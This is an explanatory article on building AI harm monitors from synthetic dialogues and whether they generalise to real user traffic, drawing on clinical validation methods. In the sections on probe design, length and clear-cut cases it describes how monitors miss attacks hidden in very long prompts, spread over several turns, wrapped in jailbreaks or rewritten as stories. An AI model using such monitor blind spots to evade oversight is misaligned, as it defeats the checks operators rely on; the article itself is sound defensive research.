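# Do safety classifiers trained on synthetic dialogues work on real user traffic?

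## How a harm monitor is built from generated conversations

A harm monitor is a classifier that scores messages or conversations with an AI chatbot for a defined kind of harm, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and triggers an action when the score passes a threshold. AI companies run monitors alongside their chatbots because training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop people who try to get around the refusals. Many monitors are trained on synthetic dialogues, which are conversations, or one side of them, that a language model wrote as training examples. They then score real traffic, the conversations that users have with a deployed system.

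A monitor that works on generated conversations may not work on real user traffic. Hospitals face a similar problem when they adopt a risk model developed on another hospital's patients, and medical statisticians have developed terms and tests for it. Many of these apply to monitors with little change.

### From conversation to flag

A harm monitor reads text and outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags any conversation that scores above it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) plots the score for 19 consecutive tokens (words or fragments of words) of one harmful request. The score starts near zero and rises as the request unfolds, and the monitor flags the request at the first token that scores above the threshold.

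The operator decides what happens when a score passes the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that cuts off the chatbot's answer partway through. In a later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a flag from the first classifier only sends the exchange to a second one, which is more accurate but uses more computing. A monitor for suicidal distress might instead display the number of a crisis line. How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. A wrongly blocked answer frustrates an innocent user, while a needless second check only uses some computing, so a first-stage classifier can flag far more exchanges. In one two-stage configuration, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier.

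Monitors also differ in whether they score only the user's message, only the chatbot's reply, or the whole exchange. The choice matters because a reply can look harmless on its own. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a user asks in a riddle how to capture "winter's breath", and the chatbot replies with a recipe for hydrochloric acid that only a reader who has seen the riddle's clues would recognize.

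### Prompted models, fine-tuned models and probes

The simplest monitor is a general-purpose language model prompted with a written policy and a transcript to classify whether the transcript violates the policy. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) prompt the model to answer "1" for a violation and "0" otherwise. They compute the score by dividing the probability the model assigns to "1" by the sum of its probabilities for "1" and "0". This method requires no training examples, but running a second model of comparable ability on all traffic can double the cost of the service.

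To fine-tune a language model, a developer adjusts its internal weights using labelled conversations. Fine-tuning can make a monitor more robust, and it lets a smaller model do the job. It also means that the model learns part of its rule from the examples instead of the written policy. Martin and Roger trained a model to detect cyber harm, then changed the question to whether the user was French. On conversations like those in its training set, the model still answered "yes" to the harmful ones, although it had answered the new question correctly before training. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed the problem. A monitor trained on synthetic dialogues can similarly learn to rely on any feature that happens to separate the generated harmful examples from the harmless ones.

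The third form, the activation probe, is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the chatbot itself. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers at every layer of its network. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, start from the plainest version, a linear probe. It takes the list of numbers **x** for each token at one middle layer, averages the lists over the conversation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds up the products:

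score = σ(**w** · mean(**x**) + b)

Here **w** holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts **w** and b until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The chatbot already computes the activations when it answers, so the probe adds almost no computation. Google DeepMind has deployed similar probes, which combine the tokens in more complex ways, in user-facing versions of Gemini.

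Probes need far less computation than language models, but results differ on which is more accurate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared all three forms on one task, spotting conversations where a mistake could have serious consequences. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models, whether prompted or fine-tuned, with roughly a millionth of the computation, though the largest prompted models did better than the probes. In cybersecurity, Alfano and colleagues found that a probe that keeps a running memory of the conversation outperformed a prompted language model. With thresholds that allowed at most 5% false alarms on harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model.

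Developers often combine different forms of monitor. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Cases below the lower threshold are treated as harmless, cases above the upper one are treated as harmful, and a prompted language model decides those in between. Sending 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error than using either component alone, though the error bars were wide.

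### Why developers generate the examples

Probes and fine-tuned models need conversations labelled as harmful or harmless. Checkervarty (2026) writes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that for probes these are "almost always synthetic", because labelled conversations are scarcest for the things developers most want to monitor. Hardly anybody asks a chatbot how to stabilise a nerve agent, for example, so a developer who drew real conversations at random would have to read an enormous number to find a few hundred examples.

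Those conversations are also private. Kramár and colleagues used some real user traffic as harmless material, with personal information removed, and Sharma and colleagues collected harmless conversations from outside contractors instead of using their own users' data. Labelling takes further work, because a security professional's question can be hard to tell from a burglar's. This is true even when a language model does the labelling. Alfano and colleagues split each conversation into passages and run each passage through a branching series of policy questions, which takes several calls to the model. They leave a passage unlabelled if the branches still disagree at the end.

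Generating the conversations avoids most of these problems. The developer specifies the kind of harmful conversation to generate, and that specification supplies the label. When the policy changes, the developer can generate a new dataset without waiting for users to violate the new policy.

### One pipeline, step by step

Martin and Roger built two synthetic datasets, one for cyber harm and one for chemical harm, and published the prompts. The pipeline begins with a written policy, which they call a constitution. Under the cyber version, the monitor should block requests for help with breaking into systems, defrauding people, obtaining stolen data or stalking someone, and allow requests about learning, defence and authorised security testing. The constitution also includes some pairs of borderline cases. In one, the monitor should block an outright request for hacking tools but allow a question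 about which tools security professionals use.

A language model then turns the policy into seeds. For this step and the next, Martin and Roger use a "helpful-only" model, without the usual training to refuse. The model writes 10 one-sentence personas. It is instructed to avoid clichés and to make each persona plausible as the author of either a harmful or a harmless request, because otherwise a monitor could learn to identify harmful users from their personas. The model also writes 200 scenarios, 100 for the block side and 100 for the allow side.

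Next come the dialogues, each with one user message and one reply. The pipeline pairs every persona with every scenario, in a block version and an allow version, and requests 15 dialogues for each combination:

10 personas × 200 scenarios × 2 versions × 15 dialogues = 60,000

That is the theoretical maximum; the actual yield was 53,333. The prompt specifies human-sounding requests with typos and unclear wording. In the block version, the reply must comply in detail, step by step, so that the monitor learns to recognize harmful answers as well as harmful questions.

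Finally, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, grades every dialogue on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether it violates the policy, whether it involves fraud and whether the user's intent is legitimate. Martin and Roger filter the dialogues by comparing these grades with the intended labels, leaving 46,623 dialogues, about 87% of those generated.

Several of these choices affect what a monitor can learn. The generator is instructed to avoid grey areas both when it invents scenarios and when it writes the dialogues, and the filter can then remove more of the doubtful cases. The harmful dialogues exclude refusals by design, although real chatbots often refuse requests for ransomware. All 46,623 dialogues come from 200 scenarios and 10 personas, so the set is much less varied than its size suggests.

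Constitutional Classifiers use the same idea with more steps. Sharma and colleagues write two lists of rules, one for harmful and one for harmless content; the harmless list for chemical weapons includes common medications and school chemistry. A helpful-only model writes queries across the categories, then both harmful and harmless outputs for each query, and another model filters out refusals. The developers expand this data by translating and paraphrasing it, varying the chatbot's background instructions, and wrapping the requests in known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). They also add attacks devised by a language model, as well as a pool of harmless conversations. They use text from real users to set the thresholds, allowing the system to wrongly block at most an extra 0.5% of multi-turn queries in WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations.

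More than one team prefers clear cases. McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, but the samples relied on a few telltale words. So they had the model invent situations first, then write messages for each one in varying tones, lengths and languages. They then discarded every message that GPT-4o had rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes, or for which its stated confidence was below 8. Sharma and colleagues likewise advise keeping generated harmless queries away from the boundary, where labels get noisy.

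Alfano and colleagues instead assign labels after generating the conversation. An attacking model pursues a harmful objective against a live target model, backtracking and changing tactics when it meets resistance. Because the target may refuse or give harmless help, the objective alone does not determine the label of the reply. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to label conversations, therefore labels each passage. This lets the data include refusals with the correct label, but it also makes the judge's interpretation of the policy the definition of harm.

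### Four counts and what they yield

Testing a monitor requires a reference standard, the procedure that decides which dialogues count as harmful. It may be a panel of experts, an LLM judge or the label that the generator was told to produce. In an invented example, a monitor scores 2,000 test dialogues, half of them harmful by the reference standard.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
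| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, 900 of 950, or about 95%. The flag rate is the share of all conversations that it flags, 950 of 2,000, or 47.5%.

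Sensitivity and the false positive rate each use a single row of the table, so they don't depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless conversations in the test set. Positive predictive value and the flag rate use both rows and depend heavily on that ratio. A test set that is half harmful therefore gives almost no idea of either figure in live service, where harm is rare. However, the operator can measure the flag rate from the logs without knowing which flags were right. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for production traffic.

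All four numbers change when the threshold moves. The AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one. If three harmful conversations score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful conversation scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

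The AUROC measures only discrimination, which is how well the scores rank the conversations. Halving all six scores leaves it at 0.89, but a monitor with its threshold at 0.5 would then flag nothing. The AUROC also averages over false positive rates that no operator would tolerate. For their stronger classifiers, Martin and Roger therefore use a variant that counts only the part of the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

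Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens. If a well-calibrated monitor gives a group of conversations an average score of 0.4, then 40% of them are harmful. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, distinguish two ways calibration can fail. Scores may be too high or too low overall, or they may be too spread out, overstating high risks and understating low ones. The second problem is typical of a model that has overfitted its development data. Because their probes were imperfectly calibrated, McKenzie and colleagues could not treat a score of 0.5 as the point of greatest doubt when choosing cases for a second opinion, so they used the median score instead.

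### Internal and external validation

In clinical research, the data used to build a model are called development data. A model's performance on these data usually overstates how well it will do on new cases. Internal validation estimates how the model would perform on further cases from the same source, for instance by holding back part of the data or by repeated resampling. External validation tests the finished model on data from another source, such as a different hospital, a different country or a later year. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, associate internal validation with reproducibility and overfitting, and external validation with transportability and benefit to patients.

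Researchers often confuse internal and external validation. Collins and colleagues object when authors split a dataset at random and call the two parts "independent", because both parts come from the same place even though no patient appears in both. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review of models that predict difficult gallbladder operations, also classifies a random split of one source population as internal validation, even if the study's authors call it external.

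By this standard, testing a monitor on a held-out slice of its synthetic data is internal validation, however large the slice. The training and test data share a policy, a generator, a set of prompts and a filter. In a pipeline like Martin and Roger's, a random split would also scatter the 15 dialogues from a single request across both sets. A high score on the held-out slice shows that the monitor can distinguish generated harmful dialogues from generated harmless ones. If the generated dialogues contain a pattern that reveals the label but doesn't occur in real users' messages, a monitor that learns the pattern will score higher on the test.

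A stricter internal test holds back whole clusters of data. Collins and colleagues recommend this for medical data from many centres, leaving out each hospital or region in turn, developing the model on the rest and testing it on the one left out. Checkervarty ran a similar test on probes, training them on one kind of conversation and testing them on the other kinds in the same generated set. The AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for replies that could injure someone and 0.80 for whether a reply followed the user's instruction. When samples from existing datasets replaced the generated ones, the figures fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. So the generated kinds seem to resemble one another more than the kinds in existing datasets do, and even this stricter test can overstate a monitor's performance if it uses only synthetic data.

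In medicine, a model's performance sometimes drops sharply between internal and external validation and sometimes barely changes. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of 45 studies on predicting sepsis and related complications after abdominal surgery, includes one model whose AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.782, another that fell from 0.78 to 0.60, and a third that fell only from 0.738 to 0.730. Nobody could have told from the internal figures which models would drop. Only 15 of the 45 studies had strictly external tests of their main model, meaning tests in another period or centre or by independent investigators, and only 9 reported an explicit calibration analysis. Collins and colleagues add that no model is ever permanently validated, and that each population in which people mean to use it needs its own validation.

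### Three ways in which a new population can differ

Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, reduce its many varieties to three basic types. In what follows, X is the input, which for a monitor is the conversation, and Y is the label, harmful or harmless.

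The distribution of conversations, P(X), can differ between training and use. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model developed on adults and then tried on children. Kramár and colleagues found that monitoring probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

The prevalence, P(Y), which is the share of cases that are positive, can differ between training and use. A test for deep vein thrombosis developed on hospital referrals was less accurate in general practice, where far fewer patients have the condition. Synthetic datasets create this kind of shift when they contain roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless dialogues. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, a paper on the same problem in medical diagnostics, over-representing a rare class causes prevalence shift even more often than a real change in how common a disease is.

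The meaning of the label can also differ, so that the same input calls for a different answer and P(Y | X) changes. For example, the link between a Covid patient's symptoms and the later course of the disease changed as people got vaccinated and new variants spread. For a monitor, the equivalent might be a security firm that wants its staff to receive working exploit code, which Martin and Roger's policy treats as a sign of a request to block. The right label would then change even if the conversations were identical.

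Earlier definitions made the types mutually exclusive. Wan and colleagues drop that condition because real populations tend to differ in several respects at once and because the types are mathematically linked. By Bayes' rule, if harm becomes rarer and nothing else changes, the probability that a given ambiguous message is harmful also falls, even though the definition of harm is the same. Distinguishing the types is still useful because they have different remedies. If only the prevalence has changed, an arithmetical correction to the scores is enough, provided the new prevalence is known. When the meaning of the label has changed, the model has to be retrained on labelled examples from the new population.

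Matching synthetic dialogues to real traffic in length, spelling and topic might not make a classifier work equally well on both, because they could still differ in ways that were not measured. Wan and colleagues describe work on sleep apnoea in which researchers picked people from the general population who matched a sleep clinic's patients on every measured characteristic. Prediction still did not work equally well in the two groups, because some of the reasons doctors refer people to a sleep clinic never appear in the data.

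## How real conversations differ from generated ones

Researchers have measured how generated conversations differ from real ones in style, length, variety and clarity. Few of them ran a harm monitor on both kinds, so we can still only infer how some of these differences affect monitoring.

### How simulated users behave

A user simulator is a language model instructed to play the user's side of a conversation, mainly to test chatbots. A model that writes training dialogues for a safety classifier does much the same thing, so how simulators write is probably a fair guide to what those dialogues contain.

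*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups played airline or shop customers, using the same 165 written tasks and the same customer-service chatbot. The simulators were wordier and more polite. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% of its turns contained polite language, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all their information at once. A person might ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulator would give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per turn, while people averaged 2.6.

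When a conversation went badly, people complained that the chatbot was being ridiculous, while user simulators were more likely to politely suggest trying something else. GPT-4o, acting as the user, changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. These rates are approximate because they come from word lists and pattern matching.

GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%, while UserLM-8b did so in only 3.0%. Because simulators can hedge either more or less than people, the gap is hard to correct with an instruction. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. The best simulator in the main study scored 76.0, and people compared with other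 people scored 92.7.

The people in that experiment were paid to play a role. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from real users' coding and writing conversations, sampled from WildChat. A language model summarised what each user wanted, and each of 24 simulators then acted out that goal. Another model described how every real and simulated user had behaved, including how they phrased requests, supplied background and reacted to answers. Mehri and colleagues sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one.

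The main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246 on coding, and the closest general-purpose model differed by 0.466 on writing. UserLM-8b was closer on writing, at 0.411, but its training data came from WildChat too.

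The simulators came fairly close to real users in what they asked for and what background they gave, but did worse on communication style and on dialogue moves such as confirming or informing. For harm monitoring, the request matters more than the style. Each simulator had received a real user's goal, whereas a developer who generates harmful requests from a written policy usually has no real goals to copy, so the developer's requests may be less realistic than those in this experiment.

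Mehri and colleagues also found that the gap looked small when they compared the raw text of the conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, which they attribute to shared vocabulary and subject matter. A developer who checks synthetic dialogues by their textual similarity to real messages could therefore miss most of the difference. Mixing two simulators that behave differently matched real users more closely than using either one alone, which supports using more than one generator.

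Neither study ran a harm monitor on its conversations. A difference in style is most likely to mislead a monitor when the style correlates with the label in the training data. If the generated harmful and harmless dialogues are equally polite, the monitor is unlikely to learn to rely on politeness. The lack of frustration in generated dialogues is a more plausible problem. If angry language appears in the training data only in threats and harassment, a monitor might flag a customer who is furious about a fee. A monitor could also miss harm if every harmful training example states its target, method and purpose in one tidy message, because real users may reveal them over several short turns. Excess hedging seems less dangerous, unless the developer combines generated harmful dialogues with harmless ones from real users, which would make hedging correlate with harm.

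### Traces of the generator

When the harmful training examples are synthetic and the harmless ones come from real users, a classifier can learn to treat the generator's overused phrases as evidence of harm, because real users rarely write them. It then gives low harm scores to real attackers who write differently. Generating both classes with the same model prevents the classifier from using the source of the text as a shortcut, but the model may still use different stock phrases for harmful and harmless requests.

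There is good evidence that classifiers pick up traces of generated text from their training data. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small text classifiers to judge the sentiment of film reviews, sort news by topic or detect spam, using real text, text written by language models or a mixture. They then tried to tell from a classifier's outputs alone whether its training data had included generated text. In one version of the test, they gave the classifier 200 generated texts and averaged the probability it assigned to the correct labels. Classifiers trained on generated text assigned higher probabilities to the correct labels, and the test used this difference to identify them with an average accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

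The classifiers' behaviour on real text also revealed that they had been trained on generated text, but mainly when they had seen no real text in training. With 200 real texts as queries, the test was 93.2% accurate for classifiers trained entirely on generated data and 67.5% accurate for those trained on mixtures. Adding real text to the training data therefore seems to make a classifier treat real text more normally, although its confidence on generated text still reveals that it was trained on such text.

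These traces did not make the classifiers fail. Wu and colleagues adjusted their generation prompts until the classifiers trained on generated text performed about as well on real test data as the others. For the news and spam tasks, the generator also paraphrased real texts, which keeps its output closer to real writing than the output of a pipeline that starts from a policy. The experiment shows that classifiers learn the generator's phrasing alongside the task, but not how often they learn it instead of the task. None of the tasks involved harmful conversations.

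A developer can look for such shortcuts directly. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes surface patterns that a text classifier might be using. The developer then tests whether the classifier uses them by running it on edited versions of the texts.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from Astroware AI on a safety classifier for user prompts, gives a clearer example from harm monitoring. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The classifier learned to associate non-Latin script with harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless prompts as well reduced the problem, but the smaller of the two released models still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages.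 The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in the languages where the classifier did poorly. Their figures don't fit that explanation well, because harmful prompts made up an even smaller share of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the false positive rate was only 22.5%.

*HaloGuard 1.0* also describes style anchoring, a remedy for prompts that look too clean. The pipeline retrieves an existing prompt from a pool and instructs the generator to imitate its length, tone and vocabulary. In the same call, the generator writes a harmful request and a harmless one on the same topic. Both inherit the same style, so style carries no information about the label. Generators also tend to write more than requested, so the pipeline requests texts shorter than the target length and keeps very terse ones from being expanded. A further step rewrites some prompts in a more human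 voice.

The benefit of anchoring is unknown because the main experiments don't include a version of the classifier trained without it. On F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, the larger model averaged 92.1 across seven public benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open classifier. But the training corpus also contains over a million prompts with translations, disguised attacks and carefully matched pairs, any of which could account for the gain.

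The choice of anchors makes the result even harder to interpret. Only 5,603 of the roughly 161,000 anchor records come from WildChat, while many others come from the training portions of four of the test benchmarks. The larger model's biggest leads over its competitors, 8.9 and 7.3 points, were on two of those four, ToxicChat and WildGuard. Exposure to the benchmarks' style may explain part of these leads, but probably not all, since the model also led by 6.4 points on an OpenAI moderation benchmark that is not among the listed anchors.

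### Length

Messages in a generated conversation can be too wordy even when the conversation as a whole is far too short. Martin and Roger's dialogues consist of one message and one reply, and the basic prompt in Checkervarty's study specifies messages of one to four sentences. Real users may send a three-word message or paste in an entire codebase.

Kramár and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how input length affects a monitor. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data were only partly synthetic. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the 1,928 short attacks, and the 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts combined real coding and chat traffic with other material from Gemini's development. Only the 41 multi-turn attacks in the listed training set were generated specifically for training. The study therefore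 mainly tests the effect of training on short prompts, regardless of whether they are synthetic.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested on data that differed from their training data. For ordinary harmless prompts, they trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. They set thresholds using prompts unrelated to coding, then tested on coding prompts. They also tested on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, on conversations that turn malicious after several turns, and on attacks disguised with known jailbreaks or rewritten as stories.

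The long prompts were short coding requests padded with the contents of software repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks had a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Of the 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 were discarded because the underlying request also appeared in the short-prompt training data.

A single rule set the threshold for every probe. It minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data:

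weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on one dataset and wᵢ is its weight. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. Suppose a lower threshold would catch another 8% of the attacks in one dataset but flag another 1% of ordinary prompts. Under this rule, the lower threshold would be worse, because 1 × 50 is more than 8 × 5. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and they wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary use.

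On short prompts, the probes performed similarly. On long ones, they differed enormously:

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
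| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. In a hypothetical example, each token of a harmful request scores +5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt whose average is above 0. A 200-token request in a 1,000-token prompt gives an average of +0.2, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the request's tokens still score +5, but they are such a small fraction of the total that the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the request.

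An attention probe should be better at this because it learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still divides by the total weight of all the tokens. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, 200 harmful tokens make up about 97% of the total weight in the short prompt. They make up only about 3% in the long one, because the small weights of hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens add up.

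Taking the highest token score in the prompt avoids this dilution, because harmless text elsewhere cannot lower the maximum. But a longer prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scored above the threshold, and tokens behaved independently, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts would trigger the monitor, and so would almost all harmless 900,000-token prompts. MultiMax probes take a maximum for each of several "heads", which are separate sets of learned weights, and add the maxima together. The version with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts, compared with 7.76% for the version with the default number of heads.

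As a compromise, the rolling-attention probe computes a weighted average within every stretch of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Text outside a stretch cannot dilute its average, and a single stray token usually has less influence than it would on a plain maximum. Kramár and colleagues trained this probe only on short prompts. Training the ordinary attention probe on both short and long prompts gave similar results but was 22 times more expensive.

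Some problems remained even with a better design or a larger model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller prompted model, missed 55.41% of the long attacks. The selected probe missed 26.25% of the multi-turn attacks and 42.46% of the attacks rewritten as stories. The long prompts were also artificial, because each contained a complete harmful request in one place, surrounded by unrelated code. In a long real conversation, the intent may emerge gradually. A probe that examines 10 tokens at a time may be good at finding a self-contained request but poor at detecting intent that builds over many messages.

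The same trade-off applies to classifiers that read text directly. The models in *HaloGuard 1.0* were trained on examples of at most 1,200 tokens. For longer inputs, *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes splitting the text into overlapping windows, classifying each one, and flagging the whole input if any window looks unsafe. This can catch a harmful passage anywhere in the input, but each additional window adds another chance of a false alarm. It can also miss a harmful request whose parts look harmless individually and never fall within the same window.

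### Kinds of conversation

Synthetic dialogues may also leave out whole kinds of conversation that occur in real traffic. How much this matters depends on what the monitor has to detect, as Checkervarty found with probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction-following. Checkervarty trained the probes on between 10 and 590 conversations generated by four language models, then tested them on 14 test sets. These contained 6,462 conversations from existing datasets, including chatbot logs, doctor–patient dialogues and records of chatbots using software tools.

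When the generation prompt described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, the probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC after only 80 examples. The instruction probes needed several hundred, and some were still improving at 590.

Part of the explanation is that training on one kind of example can also improve a probe's performance on other kinds. Checkervarty removed all examples of the kind being tested from the training data and measured how much of the probe's improvement remained. The probe kept 95% of its improvement on high-stakes situations and 90% on harmful replies, but only about two thirds on instruction-following. In that category, learning to spot unjustified refusals does little to help a probe spot answers that contradict their source.

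The previous section mentioned that probes transferred better between generated kinds than between kinds drawn from existing datasets. A further comparison helps to explain why. Each figure below is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind of conversation and tested on others:

| What the probe detects | Generated training data, generated test data | Generated training data, existing test data | Existing training data, existing test data |
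|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Following the instruction | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Replacing the generated test data with existing data lowered the AUROC by 0.13 to 0.18, with the training data unchanged. Replacing the generated training data as well changed it less, and not always in the same direction. Most of the advantage in the first column therefore seems to come from an easier test.

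The easier test also distorts planning. Checkervarty proposes a rule for how many times more examples a mixed training set needs than a set containing only the kind being tested:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds, and T is the AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others. If T is 1, one kind covers all the rest and R is 1. If T is 0.5, which is chance, R equals K. For instruction-following, which has six kinds, the generated data give T = 0.80 and so R = 3.0, which understates the problem by about half, since the measured value was about 6.3. The existing datasets give T = 0.59 and R = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7.

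Generating the right kinds of conversation does not close the gap completely. Probes trained on existing examples of the same kind as the test reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Those trained on generated examples of that kind levelled off at typical values between 0.84 and 0.96 as more examples were added. The instructions specified the right kind of conversation, but the generator did not reproduce it faithfully. Using prompts that a language model wrote after reading samples from the test distribution raised the AUROC by up to 0.23, but a developer has no such samples of real traffic before launch.

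When dialogues were generated without any description of the test conversations, adding more of them could make the probes worse. The average AUROC of instruction probes trained on dialogues from Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590. With 590 examples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it was 0.789. The number of generated dialogues is therefore a poor guide to how well they cover real use.

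The existing datasets in this study still differ from real traffic. Half the conversations in each test set are positive examples, and several sets are made up of constructed pairs, in which the same user message gets a good and a bad reply. Live traffic probably contains many more kinds of conversation than the four to six tested for each probe, so the results are better evidence that transfer varies than of how much performance a probe would lose in a deployed product.

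### Clear-cut cases

Medical researchers use the term "spectrum bias" for the error that arises when a diagnostic test is evaluated on an unrepresentative range of patients. A blood test might easily distinguish people with advanced disease from healthy volunteers. But a doctor in an ordinary clinic has to use it on people with mild disease and people with other conditions that cause similar symptoms. The same test will usually make more mistakes on these patients.

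Synthetic data can produce the same error. Many developers discard ambiguous dialogues, as the previous section described. If they also remove them from the test data, they measure the monitor only on easy cases.

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatantly harmful conversations but only 60% of borderline ones. On a test set with no borderline cases, its sensitivity is 95%. If four in ten harmful conversations in real traffic are borderline, its sensitivity there is

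0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%.

The false positive rate depends on how difficult the harmless conversations are, just as the detection rate depends on how difficult the harmful ones are. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of ordinary messages and 20% of harmless messages that resemble attacks. If one in ten harmless messages in real traffic resembles an attack, the monitor's false positive rate is 2.9%, compared with 1% when it is tested only on ordinary messages.

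Kramár and colleagues found that their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts but 6.71% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, such as requests to explain how a famous breach happened. It flagged 11.48% of multi-turn conversations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier, flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts and 14.09% of the short security questions.

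Generators may produce clear-cut text even without a filter. Wu and colleagues found that generated texts from different classes were easier to separate than real ones. They suggest this is because the generator writes each text to fit a label and so fills it with features typical of that label. Classifiers trained on real data also tended to label the generated texts correctly. A real user has no label in mind and may write a message that fits neither class well.

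Test sets of text written by people can also leave out ambiguous cases. The high-stakes test sets that Checkervarty took from McKenzie and colleagues exclude conversations that GPT-4o rated in the middle of the scale, as does McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic training data. The AUROC of 0.87 for transfer between existing high-stakes datasets was therefore measured without those conversations. It would probably be lower if they were included, although testing this would require deciding how to label them. The data for harmful replies were also filtered, since a pair of conversations could enter only if two separate judgements by a language model agreed.

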